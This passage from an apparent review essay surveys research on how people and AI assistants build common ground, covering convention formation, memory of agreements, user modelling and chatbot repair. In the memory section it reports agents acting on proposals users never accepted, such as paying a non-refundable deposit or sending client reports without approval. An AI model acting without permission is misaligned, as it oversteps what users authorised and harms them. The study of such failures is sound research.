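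The change in length is easier to interpret. Between the first and second time a piece came up, people's descriptions fell from 29 words to 15, and the models' from 72 to 69. It doesn't depend on the end of the sessions, by which point the models had had less chance to adapt. Their games ended as soon as one model mentioned a label the researchers had put on the pieces, so each piece came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The game also didn't reward short messages.

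A high score can also be misleading, because models can score close to people while conversing very differently. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of older models on PhotoBook, a game in which each player sees a set of photographs and the two must work out which ones they share. Over three rounds, GPT-4.1 pairs scored 15.0 out of 18, and human pairs scored 16.6. The GPT-4.1 pairs used 800 words in 15 turns, while the human pairs used 338 words in 74 turns.

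Some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying. The models tended to reveal their answers, and their partners then adopted them. Copying works only when both players happen to have the same correct answers, as they did in about 37 percent of rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than 0.1. When Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to 0.26.

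Other models have shown a similar weakness. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, cites a study by Zhao and Conwell in which five models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, did not develop shared names for tangrams the way human pairs do. All the models in these experiments now have successors, so the results describe models only up to late 2025.

### Rewarding short names that work

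Developers can train models to shorten their descriptions. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often describe something at length and later refer to it more briefly. They trained open models to prefer the shorter phrase for a later mention but the full phrase for the first, since opening with an abbreviation would rely on common ground that didn't exist yet.

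The researchers tested the models in a game that used words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe an everyday item, such as a dustpan, without naming it. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26 percent over the game, while the listener, another model, became more accurate. The scripts contained no such games, so the models had learned something more general than how to play this one.

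*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used no human examples of shortening. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of the same picture, and a listener model guessed the picture from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. If the descriptions had 12, 9, 5 and 3 words and only the 3-word one failed, training would favour the 5-word one over the other three.

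They then tested the speaker, based on Google's open model Gemma 3, with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and listeners' success rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the last repetition, people also chose faster than with models that had not had this training. The model reused its own words from earlier turns, though the training never rewarded this, and dropped details that turned out to be unnecessary.

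Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 percent during the game. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance. This fits the account in *From partners to populations*, in which a speaker needs both a reason to be understood and a reason to save words. In these tests, though, the model always spoke, and the person could only choose a picture, not propose a name. The tests therefore show that people can learn a model's short names, but not that a person and a model can work out a name together.

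Human speakers also don't all follow the same pattern. Hua and colleagues excluded from their comparison the 35.5 percent of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, some apparently because they thought the game required it. Vaduguru and colleagues found a similar group of speakers, and listeners took longer to respond to them.

### What a short name is evidence of

When a person shortens a description and their partner still understands it, this shows both that speaking takes effort and that the pair can now rely on their history. If a model keeps writing 56 words, this shows only that extra words take it little effort. It might manage just as well with two, as Jones and colleagues' model pairs did once they were told to be brief. A model's failure to shorten its descriptions is therefore weak evidence that it lacks common ground with its partner.

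A better test would check whether a description still works for someone who missed the earlier rounds. Schober and Clark had people listen to recordings of such games and try to do the matcher's task. These overhearers did worse than the original matchers, who could ask questions and help choose the descriptions. Researchers could also show a model's late descriptions to a new copy of the same model. If the new copy did as well as the original partner, the descriptions would not depend on any agreement between the model and that partner. None of the experiments above tested models this way.

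A description that anyone can understand may still be the better choice. If two agents exchange long descriptions and make no mistakes, they lose little by having no pact. But long messages may cause problems for models too. Imai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's scores may have fallen over the rounds because the amount of text grew, and Wang and colleagues' models also made more mistakes later in their sessions.

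Message length matters more when a person has to read the messages, because reading takes effort. Even then, word count is only a rough guide to that effort. A long description that stays the same is easy to recognise the third time, while a shorter one with new details makes the reader check whether it still means the same thing. Response time, which Vaduguru and colleagues measured, captures the effort of both reading and checking.

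Training for brevity also carries a risk outside games. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that a model could keep a product recommendation short by leaving out something the buyer ought to know. In a game with four pictures, the listener only needs enough detail to choose the right one, and their next guess shows whether they had it, whereas a buyer may never find out what the model left out.

Short names also depend on both partners remembering what they stand for. If a developer and an agent call a piece of code "the old importer", the name saves them time as long as the agent still has the conversation where they agreed on it. A colleague who joins later, or an agent that starts again without that record, will need the full description.

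## Remembering what was agreed between conversations

Two colleagues who start calling a piece of code "the old importer" on Monday can usually use the name again on Thursday, because both were there when they agreed on it and each expects the other to remember. In *Using Language*, Clark treats such an agreement as one kind of basis for common ground. When two people agree to meet at Jordan Hall at eight, their agreement gives them that basis, as the candle does for Ann and Bob. If one had suggested Jordan Hall and the other had changed the subject, they would have no such basis, and the first would be wise to check before setting out.

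Personal common ground therefore depends on remembering particular events and who took part in them. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that people who took part in a conversation remembered it better than people who overheard all of it. A partner's presence can also remind a speaker of what the two agreed. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers settled on a name for a figure with one partner, then used a different name with another partner for four rounds. When the first partner returned, the speakers went smoothly back to the first name.

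### What an assistant carries over

An ordinary conversation does not change the language model itself. The model works from the text it receives with each request, which normally includes the earlier messages in that conversation. In a new conversation, the only information it has from earlier ones is what the assistant's software adds, such as saved notes, retrieved passages, or a summary.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that in August 2026 Claude began saving notes by topic during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. Users can read, edit and delete each note. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations, and its replies link to the ones it used.

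ChatGPT can use saved notes, past conversations, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Its newer version continually updates a summary of what it has learned. Users can read this summary, but it may leave out things that ChatGPT can still use. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may be incomplete too.

According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 could take in about a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once, but a user's emails and photos often came to far more. Google's software therefore selected and condensed what seemed relevant. In January 2026, Google was still working on some of Gemini's mistakes. Gemini might recommend the sequel to a book the user had bought but returned, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they didn't usually eat steak.

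Summarizing a conversation can also remove the evidence of an agreement. A note that reads "Accept invitations when the calendar is free" may correctly record what the assistant suggested, but it doesn't show whether the user agreed.

### When the user never said yes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested agents for Grounding Awareness, their term for the ability to tell an accepted proposal from one the user ignored. In one scenario, a user mentions an invitation from Marta, a friend from painting class. The assistant offers to accept it, and to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user then responds in one of several ways. Months later, a colleague, Kevin, invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening.

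| Version | What happens after the first invitation | What the agent should do about Kevin's |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The user says, "Perfect, make that the default going forward" | Accept it |
| Ignored | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask first |
| Limited | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class | Ask first |
| Revised | The user agrees, but later tells the assistant to ask before replying | Ask first |
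| Absent | The assistant never makes the proposal | It has no arrangement to follow |

The researchers wrote 160 scenarios for ten fictional users, half about preferences and half about delegated tasks or working conventions. Each scenario had five versions with the same final request, which made 800 tests. They placed the scenarios in histories of 18 conversations spread over two to five months. They added 274 tests with a request that fell within the user's limit, such as an invitation from another friend in the painting class.

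The main score, sensitivity, compares the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario:

sensitivity = average of s(accepted) × s(ignored)

Here s is 1 if the agent does the right thing and 0 if it doesn't, so a pair scores 1 only if the agent acts after the user accepted the proposal and asks after the user ignored it. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0, and one that tossed a coin between acting and asking would average 0.25.

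Chen and colleagues tested four models with four memory systems that developers can add to an agent. They also tested each model with the full history and with no history.

| Model | No history | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
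| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The best score was 0.23. Without any history, the two versions look identical to the agent, so it can only get a pair right by luck. Qwen scored 0.10 without history and only 0.14 with the full history. The agents mostly did the same thing whether or not the user had agreed. For example, with the four memory systems, Gemini carried out between 72 and 84 percent of the proposals that users had ignored.

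A second score, contextual selectivity, measures how well the agent handles agreements with limits. The agent must both act on requests within the user's limit and ask about those outside it. DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.43, when given the full history.

These models were all small and cheap, and larger ones may do better. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory. But poor memory in the usual sense doesn't explain the low scores, since Qwen with LangMem scored 0.75 on an existing test of keeping up with a user's changing preferences.

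Remembering more of what the assistant had said could even make things worse. The researchers measured false common ground as the share of ignored proposals that an agent carried out anyway. For Qwen with Mem0, this share was 0.26. It rose to 0.53 when they added the content of the assistant's proposals to the agent's notes, and fell back to 0.29 when they also added whether the user had accepted each one. Adding the content alone raised false common ground in all eight combinations they reported, though in one case only from 0.84 to 0.85.

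In one scenario, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically, and the user had never replied. Three agents using MemOS asked before paying a non-refundable $95 deposit. Once their notes included the earlier offer, all three made the booking.

### Writing, retrieval and action

Evidence of an agreement can be lost when the system writes its notes or when it retrieves them. The agent can also have the evidence and fail to use it. Chen and colleagues sorted the errors by which of these three failures caused them. The table leaves out errors that fitted none of these groups, so the rows don't add up to 100 percent.

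| | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Wrong action despite the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |

In one of LangMem's writing errors, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. LangMem recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four agents later bought an author-narrated audiobook without asking her, and Qwen told her this was her preference.

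A-Mem usually stored enough to show whether the user had agreed, but it never retrieved that evidence. It searches for notes that resemble the current request, and a reply like "Perfect, make that the default going forward" doesn't resemble a request about invitations. People rarely repeat the subject when they say yes, so their agreement is hard to find by searching for the topic.

Errors in action are the most surprising, because the agent has the evidence available. In one history, the assistant had announced that it would send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied with a question about a basketball game. Later the user mentioned that a report was ready. All four agents had the whole conversation, yet they all sent the report. Applying Traum's test, described earlier, would have prevented the mistake. The basketball question would make just as much sense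 if the assistant had never mentioned reports, so it is no evidence that the user accepted the plan.

The same problem appeared in Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents with their own memory. When these agents stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. With Qwen as the model, turning memory on raised false common ground by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis, but it also reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 24 and 12 points, respectively.

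Some of these scores depend on what counts as a mistake. Human judges agreed with the researchers about the right action 88 percent of the time, and most disagreements were about agents that acted but stated their assumptions. Accepting that behavior as correct raised the sensitivity of Hermes with Qwen from 0.21 to 0.37, while OpenJarvis stayed at 0.13.

### Keeping a record of agreements

Chen and colleagues propose the Grounding Layer, which can be added to existing models and memory systems. After each conversation, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, any limits, and the words that show this. Before the agent does anything with consequences, it has to find the relevant entry and follow fixed rules, such as asking first if the user hasn't accepted. It then searches the original conversations for anything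 the ledger missed. Like Traum's grounding units, the ledger keeps a proposal open until the user responds, but it does so across months instead of within one conversation.

Sensitivity rose in all ten tested combinations of model and memory. For Qwen with LangMem, it rose from 0.21 to 0.51, and the share of cases in which the agent acted without permission fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Even the best combination reached only 0.56, so agents still got many pairs wrong.

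The ledger accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers also tried the same rules and access to old conversations without a ledger. Using MemOS, DeepSeek scored 0.27 without the ledger and 0.44 with it, but for Qwen the difference was too small to be significant.

Better reasoning may help most when the model has a record of what the user accepted. When DeepSeek had only the full history, turning on its reasoning raised sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.16. When it had notes stating whether the user had accepted, reasoning raised sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.73.

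Real users rarely accept or ignore a proposal as clearly as the fictional ones did. In a sample of WildChat conversations, the researchers found 395 proposals by an assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7 percent of them without limits, went along with 41 percent without saying yes, and didn't respond to 24 percent. Suppose an assistant offers to sign someone up for in-person sessions from now on, and she replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." She has probably accepted this sign-up, but not necessarily all future ones. A ledger would need to record those two kinds of permission separately. The assistant could also ask her once whether she wants this every time, which takes little effort if the answer will apply for months.

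### Learning by watching

An assistant can learn about someone without asking them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer and writes statements about that person, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with full confidence that the person is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need a suit. As new evidence comes in, the system looks up related statements and revises them. Someone writing a paper can then ask for help with "this section", and the assistant can identify which section they mean.

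In the first study, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 percent as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence. To see how well the confidence scores worked in general, Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the system's confidence in a statement, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17, while giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so the system's confidence values added little overall.

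In the second study, five people ran the system for five days with an assistant that used the statements to make suggestions. They judged 79 percent of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that results from always giving a confidence of 0.5. The researchers attribute the error to too little confidence, which is safer than too much. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a plan for moving house that accounted for her roommate, their budget and the date. Another 21 percent of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when the assistant tried to carry them out.

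Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system afterwards. However, all five knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, and one said he would never have installed it otherwise. The models behind the system are now old, and newer ones may make better inferences from the same screenshots.

### What only the assistant knows

By Clark's definition, observation alone doesn't build common ground, though Shaikh and colleagues describe their system as building it that way. An assistant that draws conclusions from someone's screen is in the same position as Ann when she watched, unnoticed, as Bob found her correction to the film listing. The person agreed to the screenshots but doesn't know what the assistant has concluded from them. Some participants forgot at times that the system was running.

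Telling the user what a recommendation is based on matters most when the assistant is wrong. In an example from Venkatachary, a user buys tickets to a heavy metal concert as a present for his brother, and Gemini concludes from the receipt that the user likes heavy metal. If it just recommends similar concerts, he may think the recommendations are poor without knowing why. If it mentions the tickets, he can see what it assumed and explain that they were a present, and the correction can become common ground.

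People often don't know what is in an assistant's saved notes either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users who donated their data. ChatGPT saved 96 percent of the notes without an explicit request in the user's message. According to labels assigned by GPT-4o, 28 percent of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent described the user's psychology, such as a fear of failure. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 percent of the time.

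Most of the notes were faithful to what people had written. But a user who mentions a worry while asking for career advice may not expect to find it in a file months later. For the file's contents to become common ground, she has to have read it, not just be able to open it, and the assistant needs some evidence that she has. Claude comes closer to this with sensitive topics such as health. Anthropic leaves them out of Claude's memory by default, and if a user chooses to include them, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" setting may do the opposite. OpenAI says it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source, so the user sees less of what the assistant can still use.

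*Common ground in artificial intelligence applications* (Diedrichsen, 2025) introduced the term "übercommon ground" for information that companies collect from people's online activity. The companies use it to improve the service, but may also pass it on without the person's consent. In a conversation, people can limit what the other person learns by choosing what to say. They have much less control when a system learns from everything on their screen, and so do their friends, who may never have heard of the system. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants marked 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations, and one participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name.

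Telling people what information an assistant has about them solves only part of this problem. Someone can know that an assistant has information about her health and still want it deleted. If she deletes the conversation in which she mentioned it, ChatGPT and Claude can both still keep a note saved from that conversation. She would then believe the information was gone, and neither she nor the assistant could reread the conversation to check what she had agreed to.

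## How people adapt to an AI partner

A user who doesn't know what an assistant has kept from earlier conversations still has to decide how much to explain when she next asks it for help. People make similar decisions when they talk to each other. Someone in Edinburgh might direct a neighbour to "the Scott Monument" but tell a visitor to look for a tall, pointed monument. Speakers shape what they say to fit what they think the listener knows, which linguists call audience design.

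Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, explain why it is harder to predict what a machine will understand than what a person will. People learn language in a fairly predictable order, so a speaker who has heard a stranger use one expression can guess which others the stranger will understand. A computer in 2010 might have had a large vocabulary for financial instruments but lacked some of the most common nouns in English, so a user who found one expression that worked could infer little about which others would.

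Current language models can interpret common nouns, but their practical judgment can be uneven in a similar way. In Li and colleagues' study of car-wash questions, models did very well with most kinds of unstated requirement but much worse when something had to be at the destination. If a person answered the easier questions correctly, an observer would reasonably expect them to get the rest right too. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that people adjust how much they rely on an AI system according to cues in the interaction. This adjustment helps only if the tasks they have seen the system do resemble the next one.

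### A robot's home town

Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005), in *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, tested how people guess what a robot knows. Students in Hong Kong watched a video of a robot talking to a researcher. Half heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a university in Hong Kong had built it. The others heard it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. All the students then estimated how likely the robot was to recognise each of 14 landmarks shown in photographs. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different students.

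| Who knows the landmark | First experiment: robot from New York / Hong Kong | Second experiment: robot from New York / Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 92% / 89% | 89% / 89% |
| Mainly people in Hong Kong | 64% / 83% | 77% / 88% |
| Mainly people in New York | 58% / 57% | 68% / 69% |
| Few people in either city | 34% / 48% | 49% / 56% |

The students expected the robot to know what people know. A program's list of landmarks might have included all 14 or none, yet the students thought the robot was much more likely to recognise the famous ones than the obscure ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the robot's origin also influenced the estimates. The figures support this for Hong Kong's landmarks, but the students thought the robot from New York was no more likely to recognise New York's landmarks than the robot from Hong Kong was. The robot's language also changed with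 its origin, so the experiments can't show which mattered.

Such guesses can affect what people say. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite, people spent less time describing a landmark if they thought the other person knew it. A robot with a local accent might therefore get shorter directions than it needs, although the robot experiments measured only these guesses.

### Copying a computer's words

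Speakers who aren't sure what a partner understands can reuse the partner's words. People also copy each other's words because a word they have just read comes to mind more easily, or because using someone else's word can be polite or friendly. Branigan and colleagues separated these explanations by changing only what people believed about their partner.

Participants typed to an unseen partner, and the two took turns naming pictures and picking out the picture the other had named. The partner was always the same scripted program, but some participants thought it was a person in another room. In one experiment, participants called an object by its usual name, such as "bench", twice and saw that the partner picked the right picture. The partner then called it by a less usual name, such as "seat". When the object came up again, participants who thought their partner was a computer switched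 to its word 67 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who thought it was a person.

Participants may have copied the computer more than the person because they doubted the computer's ability and chose the word they thought it was most likely to understand. If they had copied a word only because it was fresh in their minds, they would have copied both partners equally. Politeness also doesn't explain why they would copy a computer more than a person.

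They kept doing this even though the computer had already understood "bench" twice. In a similar experiment, participants believed their partner was a native or non-native speaker of English. Without feedback, they copied the non-native speaker more, but once they saw that the partner understood their words, the difference disappeared. People seem to have revised their opinion of a human partner more readily than of a computer, though this compares separate experiments.

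People copied a program's words more when its start-up screen made it seem less capable. Some participants saw a screen for a "Basic" version with a copyright date of 1987 and a review praising its low price. Others saw an up-to-date "Advanced" version with a review of its impressive features. The program behaved identically for both groups and made no errors. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern over five experiments, which included both typed and spoken conversation. All this work predates today's chatbots. If copying depends on doubts about a partner's ability, people who think highly of a current chatbot should copy it less.

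Copying can also backfire when a system produces words it can't process as input. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a student using a library catalogue whose prompt began with the word "PLEASE". The student typed a request that also began with "Please", and the catalogue rejected the word as an invalid command.

### What each side can see of the other

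The anthropologist Lucy Suchman described a more general difficulty in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The users talked about what they were doing and what puzzled them, but the machine could register only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. So it could display the next instruction when they were already confused, and they would try to interpret it as a response to what they had just done.

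Brennan's main concern was how little evidence users get from the computer. In one of her examples, Don copies two reports into what he believes is a folder called "public". He has forgotten to create the folder, so the system saves the first report as a file with that name and then overwrites it with the second. After each command, it displays only its usual prompt. Users who have had this happen learn to list a folder's contents after every change. Brennan uses the term "the grounding problem" for the extra effort users have to make to keep things on track.

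People's efforts to be understood sometimes make things worse. When a speech system doesn't respond, they may repeat themselves, shout or pronounce each word with exaggerated care. Exaggerated speech differs from the speech the system was trained on, so the system is less likely to recognise the words.

Brennan proposed that a system should show how it has interpreted a command, and that the amount of feedback should depend on the risk. If a user asks to read her email, the system might answer, "I heard you say Read email messages." This lets her correct a mistake without knowing how speech recognition works. If the system interprets a command as "delete", it should ask for confirmation before acting. Once it has interpreted many commands correctly, it can stop repeating them and only report, for example, that there are five new messages.

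### Hints and sarcasm

People can try the same indirect remarks with a chatbot that writes ordinary sentences as they would with a person. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) asked 32 Hungarian students to chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days to get to know it. BlenderBot, now an old model, often contradicted itself or took idioms literally. When a student asked whether the cat had got its tongue, it replied that this was exactly what had happened and that it was angry with its cat.

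The students often began by hinting. One who had heard enough about a stand-up comedian said they didn't like stand-up and had no favourite comedian, but BlenderBot recommended the same man again. Another tried sarcasm without success and then asked, "Can we switch subjects?" BlenderBot agreed and asked about the student's spare time. Dombi and colleagues see this change from hints to plain requests as audience design (they call it recipient design), with students adapting to what they had learned about the chatbot. Not all the students made the change.

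Conversations grew from an average of 30 turns on the first day to 37 on the second and 39 on the third. On each of the later days, eight or nine students opened by referring to an earlier conversation. Dombi and colleagues take such changes as signs of growing common ground, but the students may simply have felt more at ease. Most conversations ended without a goodbye, often just after BlenderBot had contradicted itself or missed the point. Smoother conversations tended to end with longer farewells.

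Newer models would understand many of these hints, but they still can't use information they haven't received. Suppose a student has a terrible meal at a restaurant that a chatbot recommended and writes, "Great tip, thanks." The student is being sarcastic, but the chatbot has no information about the meal. Petrasch, in *The Illusory Transparency of Intention*, reported two studies of such cases at a 2026 psychology conference, one with screenshots of chats and one with spoken exchanges. Participants read background information that the chatbot did not have and judged whether it would interpret a student's last remark as sarcastic. They were more likely to think it would when the background was negative.

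The background couldn't have affected the chatbot's interpretation, so the participants must have let their own knowledge influence their answers. People make the same mistake about other people. Petrasch's studies did not compare chatbots with human partners, so they don't show whether the mistake is more common with chatbots.

### Asking less when the partner is a machine

When a partner says something that makes no sense, a listener can ask what it means or let it go. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) tested whether people ask less often if they know their partner is a chatbot. Corti's thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method*, includes the study and describes its method.

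Each of 108 adults spoke aloud for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot that builds its replies from past conversations with people. Half read its replies on a screen. The others sat opposite a woman who repeated the replies she heard through a hidden earpiece. Within each half, the researchers told some people that the words came from a chatbot and told the others nothing. They then counted how often people signalled that they hadn't understood a remark, excluding trouble hearing it.

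The table shows the odds of such a response relative to the odds for people who faced the woman and did not know about the chatbot. The last figure comes from combining the effects Corti reports.

| | Not told | Told that the words came from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Woman speaks the replies | 1 | 0.59 |
| Replies appear on a screen | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Odds differ from percentages. If people in the first group had questioned 20 of every 100 remarks, those in the other groups would have questioned between 11 and 15.

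The study found less effort only in how often people asked Cleverbot to explain its remarks. When Cleverbot signalled that it hadn't understood, people in all four groups were about equally willing to explain themselves, although there were only 210 such cases. Asking Cleverbot for an explanation was rarely worthwhile, because on average it clarified its remarks successfully only 22 percent of the time. People who knew that they were talking to a chatbot could attribute a strange remark to that, and had little reason to expect a better explanation if they asked. Corti and Gillespie interpret the lower rate of asking as less effort towards common ground, but it may also have been a sensible use of effort. An experiment with a chatbot that explains itself well could help to distinguish between these interpretations.

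If people keep asking for clarification less often, even when they would get good answers, more mistakes will go unnoticed. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research showing that people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes in ordinary conversation. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the more serious meaning, and the ministry's assistant reads the letter as an order and summarises it for the minister. Nobody has an obvious occasion to ask what the head of state meant. Abbaschian cites Corti and Gillespie in support, but their participants were speaking directly to a chatbot. A minister who believes the letter came from a colleague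 might be more willing to question it.

### Making systems seem more human

Making AI systems seem more human may do little to get people to ask more, because an honest designer has to tell them that a machine is choosing the words. People in Corti and Gillespie's study asked most when they faced a woman and did not know that a chatbot had chosen her words. Among those who knew, the odds of asking were 0.59 with the woman and 0.52 with a screen, so her presence seems to have made little difference, though the study was too small to rule out a larger one.

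A human appearance also changes what people believe about the source of their partner's words. In another experiment in Corti's thesis, 58 people talked to Cleverbot and then had to decide whether their partner was passing on a chatbot's words or was a person pretending to be a chatbot. Of the 28 who had faced a woman, 22 thought their partner was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who had read the replies on a screen.

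In the naming experiments, people who believed their partner was human were much less likely to adopt its words. A more humanlike system might therefore lead its users to ask more questions but take less care with their wording. Dombi and colleagues also expect people who see a chatbot as more human to assume more common ground and adapt to it less, though they did not ask the students how human BlenderBot seemed. None of these studies measured both kinds of effort together in people using current systems.

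### Teaching people how the system works

The other remedy is to explain to people how a system perceives and works, as van der Meulen and colleagues recommend. A little information, like that on the start-up screens, can change how people talk to a system, and they may keep believing it despite what they see later. That is useful if the information is accurate, but an advertisement could have the same effect. Information about a particular system may also go out of date when its developer changes the model.

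An explanation of an AI system is most useful when it shows people what to do differently. A general warning that the system can make mistakes doesn't help them decide which details to supply. But a user who learns that a voice assistant first turns her speech into text can say outright that she is joking, and if she learns that it receives one picture of her screen per second, she can mention an error message that disappeared quickly.

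Knowing such facts may not be enough in the middle of a conversation. Petrasch's participants could have worked out that the chatbot had no access to the background information, but they still let that information affect their answers. The kind of feedback Brennan proposed can reveal a wrong assumption when it matters. If the chatbot replies that it is glad the student enjoyed the restaurant, the student knows at once that it missed the sarcasm. Users still need explanations for mistakes that the reply doesn't reveal, such as assuming the system has considered a detail it never received.

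Developers can also change how the system behaves. Körner's *Finding Common Ground with a Chatbot*, from the same 2026 conference, reports an experiment in which people had to put complex shapes in the right order over four rounds, with help from a customised version of ChatGPT that had the correct order. People got faster over the rounds, and their times fell more when the chatbot was instructed to use grounding strategies. Körner concludes that this version established more common ground. Practice could explain why both groups got faster, but not why one group improved more. Accuracy matters as well as speed, though, and in the basket task people directed by GPT-5.2 became less accurate from round to round.

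### Does the person do nearly all the work?

Wray and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that grounding between people and machines is usually "one-sided and fixed". They mean that the person does almost all the work of creating common ground, and that the machine doesn't adapt to what the person knows, prefers and expects, so the person has to adapt to the machine. They were writing about military teams and the systems of the time.

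Some AI systems can now adapt how they establish common ground with a user, though not always well. Assistants save notes about a user's preferences, and developers have trained models to ask useful questions and to shorten their descriptions when a partner understands them.

Whether grounding is still one-sided depends partly on what counts as work. In the basket task, the person had to read all of GPT-5.2's long confirmations and still notice whether the right basket was in place, even though the confirmations look like a lot of grounding by the model. The chatbot logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied are better evidence that grounding is still one-sided, because users repaired misunderstandings far more often than the models asked for clarification.

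Pütz uses examples of repair to argue that chatbots deal with trouble by using feedback from their human partners, rather than by understanding the situation. Pütz therefore recommends developing a new communicative competence instead of improving the systems' computing skills. The examples support the first half of this advice better than the second. People need to learn when and how to correct a chatbot, but they can't give feedback on a mistake they haven't noticed. Changes to the system can help them notice mistakes, as the more precise messages in the block puzzle did.

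## Whether an AI system can be a party to common ground

Suppose a user tells an assistant that "quarter" always means a fiscal quarter at her company, and the assistant replies that it will use fiscal quarters from now on. If a new colleague had given that reply, the meaning of "quarter" would now be common ground between her and the colleague. The assistant may write the same reports the colleague would have written. Theories of common ground differ on whether that is enough for the assistant to share common ground with her. Some require each party to have beliefs, others require commitments, and others require little more than the right kind of memory.

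### Stalnaker's definition

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives a strict definition. A proposition φ is common ground in a group if all of these are true:

- everyone accepts φ for the purpose of the conversation;
- everyone believes that everyone accepts φ;
- everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts φ, and so on without end.

To accept something, in this sense, is to treat it as true for some reason, usually because one believes it. But people also accept things for the sake of argument or to plan for an emergency. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but he also knows whom she means, and he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter. It can then be common ground between them that the man is drinking a martini,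 although Bob doesn't believe it.

A language model seems able to treat something as true in this way. If a user writes that she has to collect her sister from the airport, the model can take it as given that she has a sister, although she never said so directly. It is harder to say whether a model has beliefs about what its user accepts, and Stalnaker requires these beliefs to be genuine. He points out that even a liar has to believe that his listener will really share the information needed to interpret the lie.

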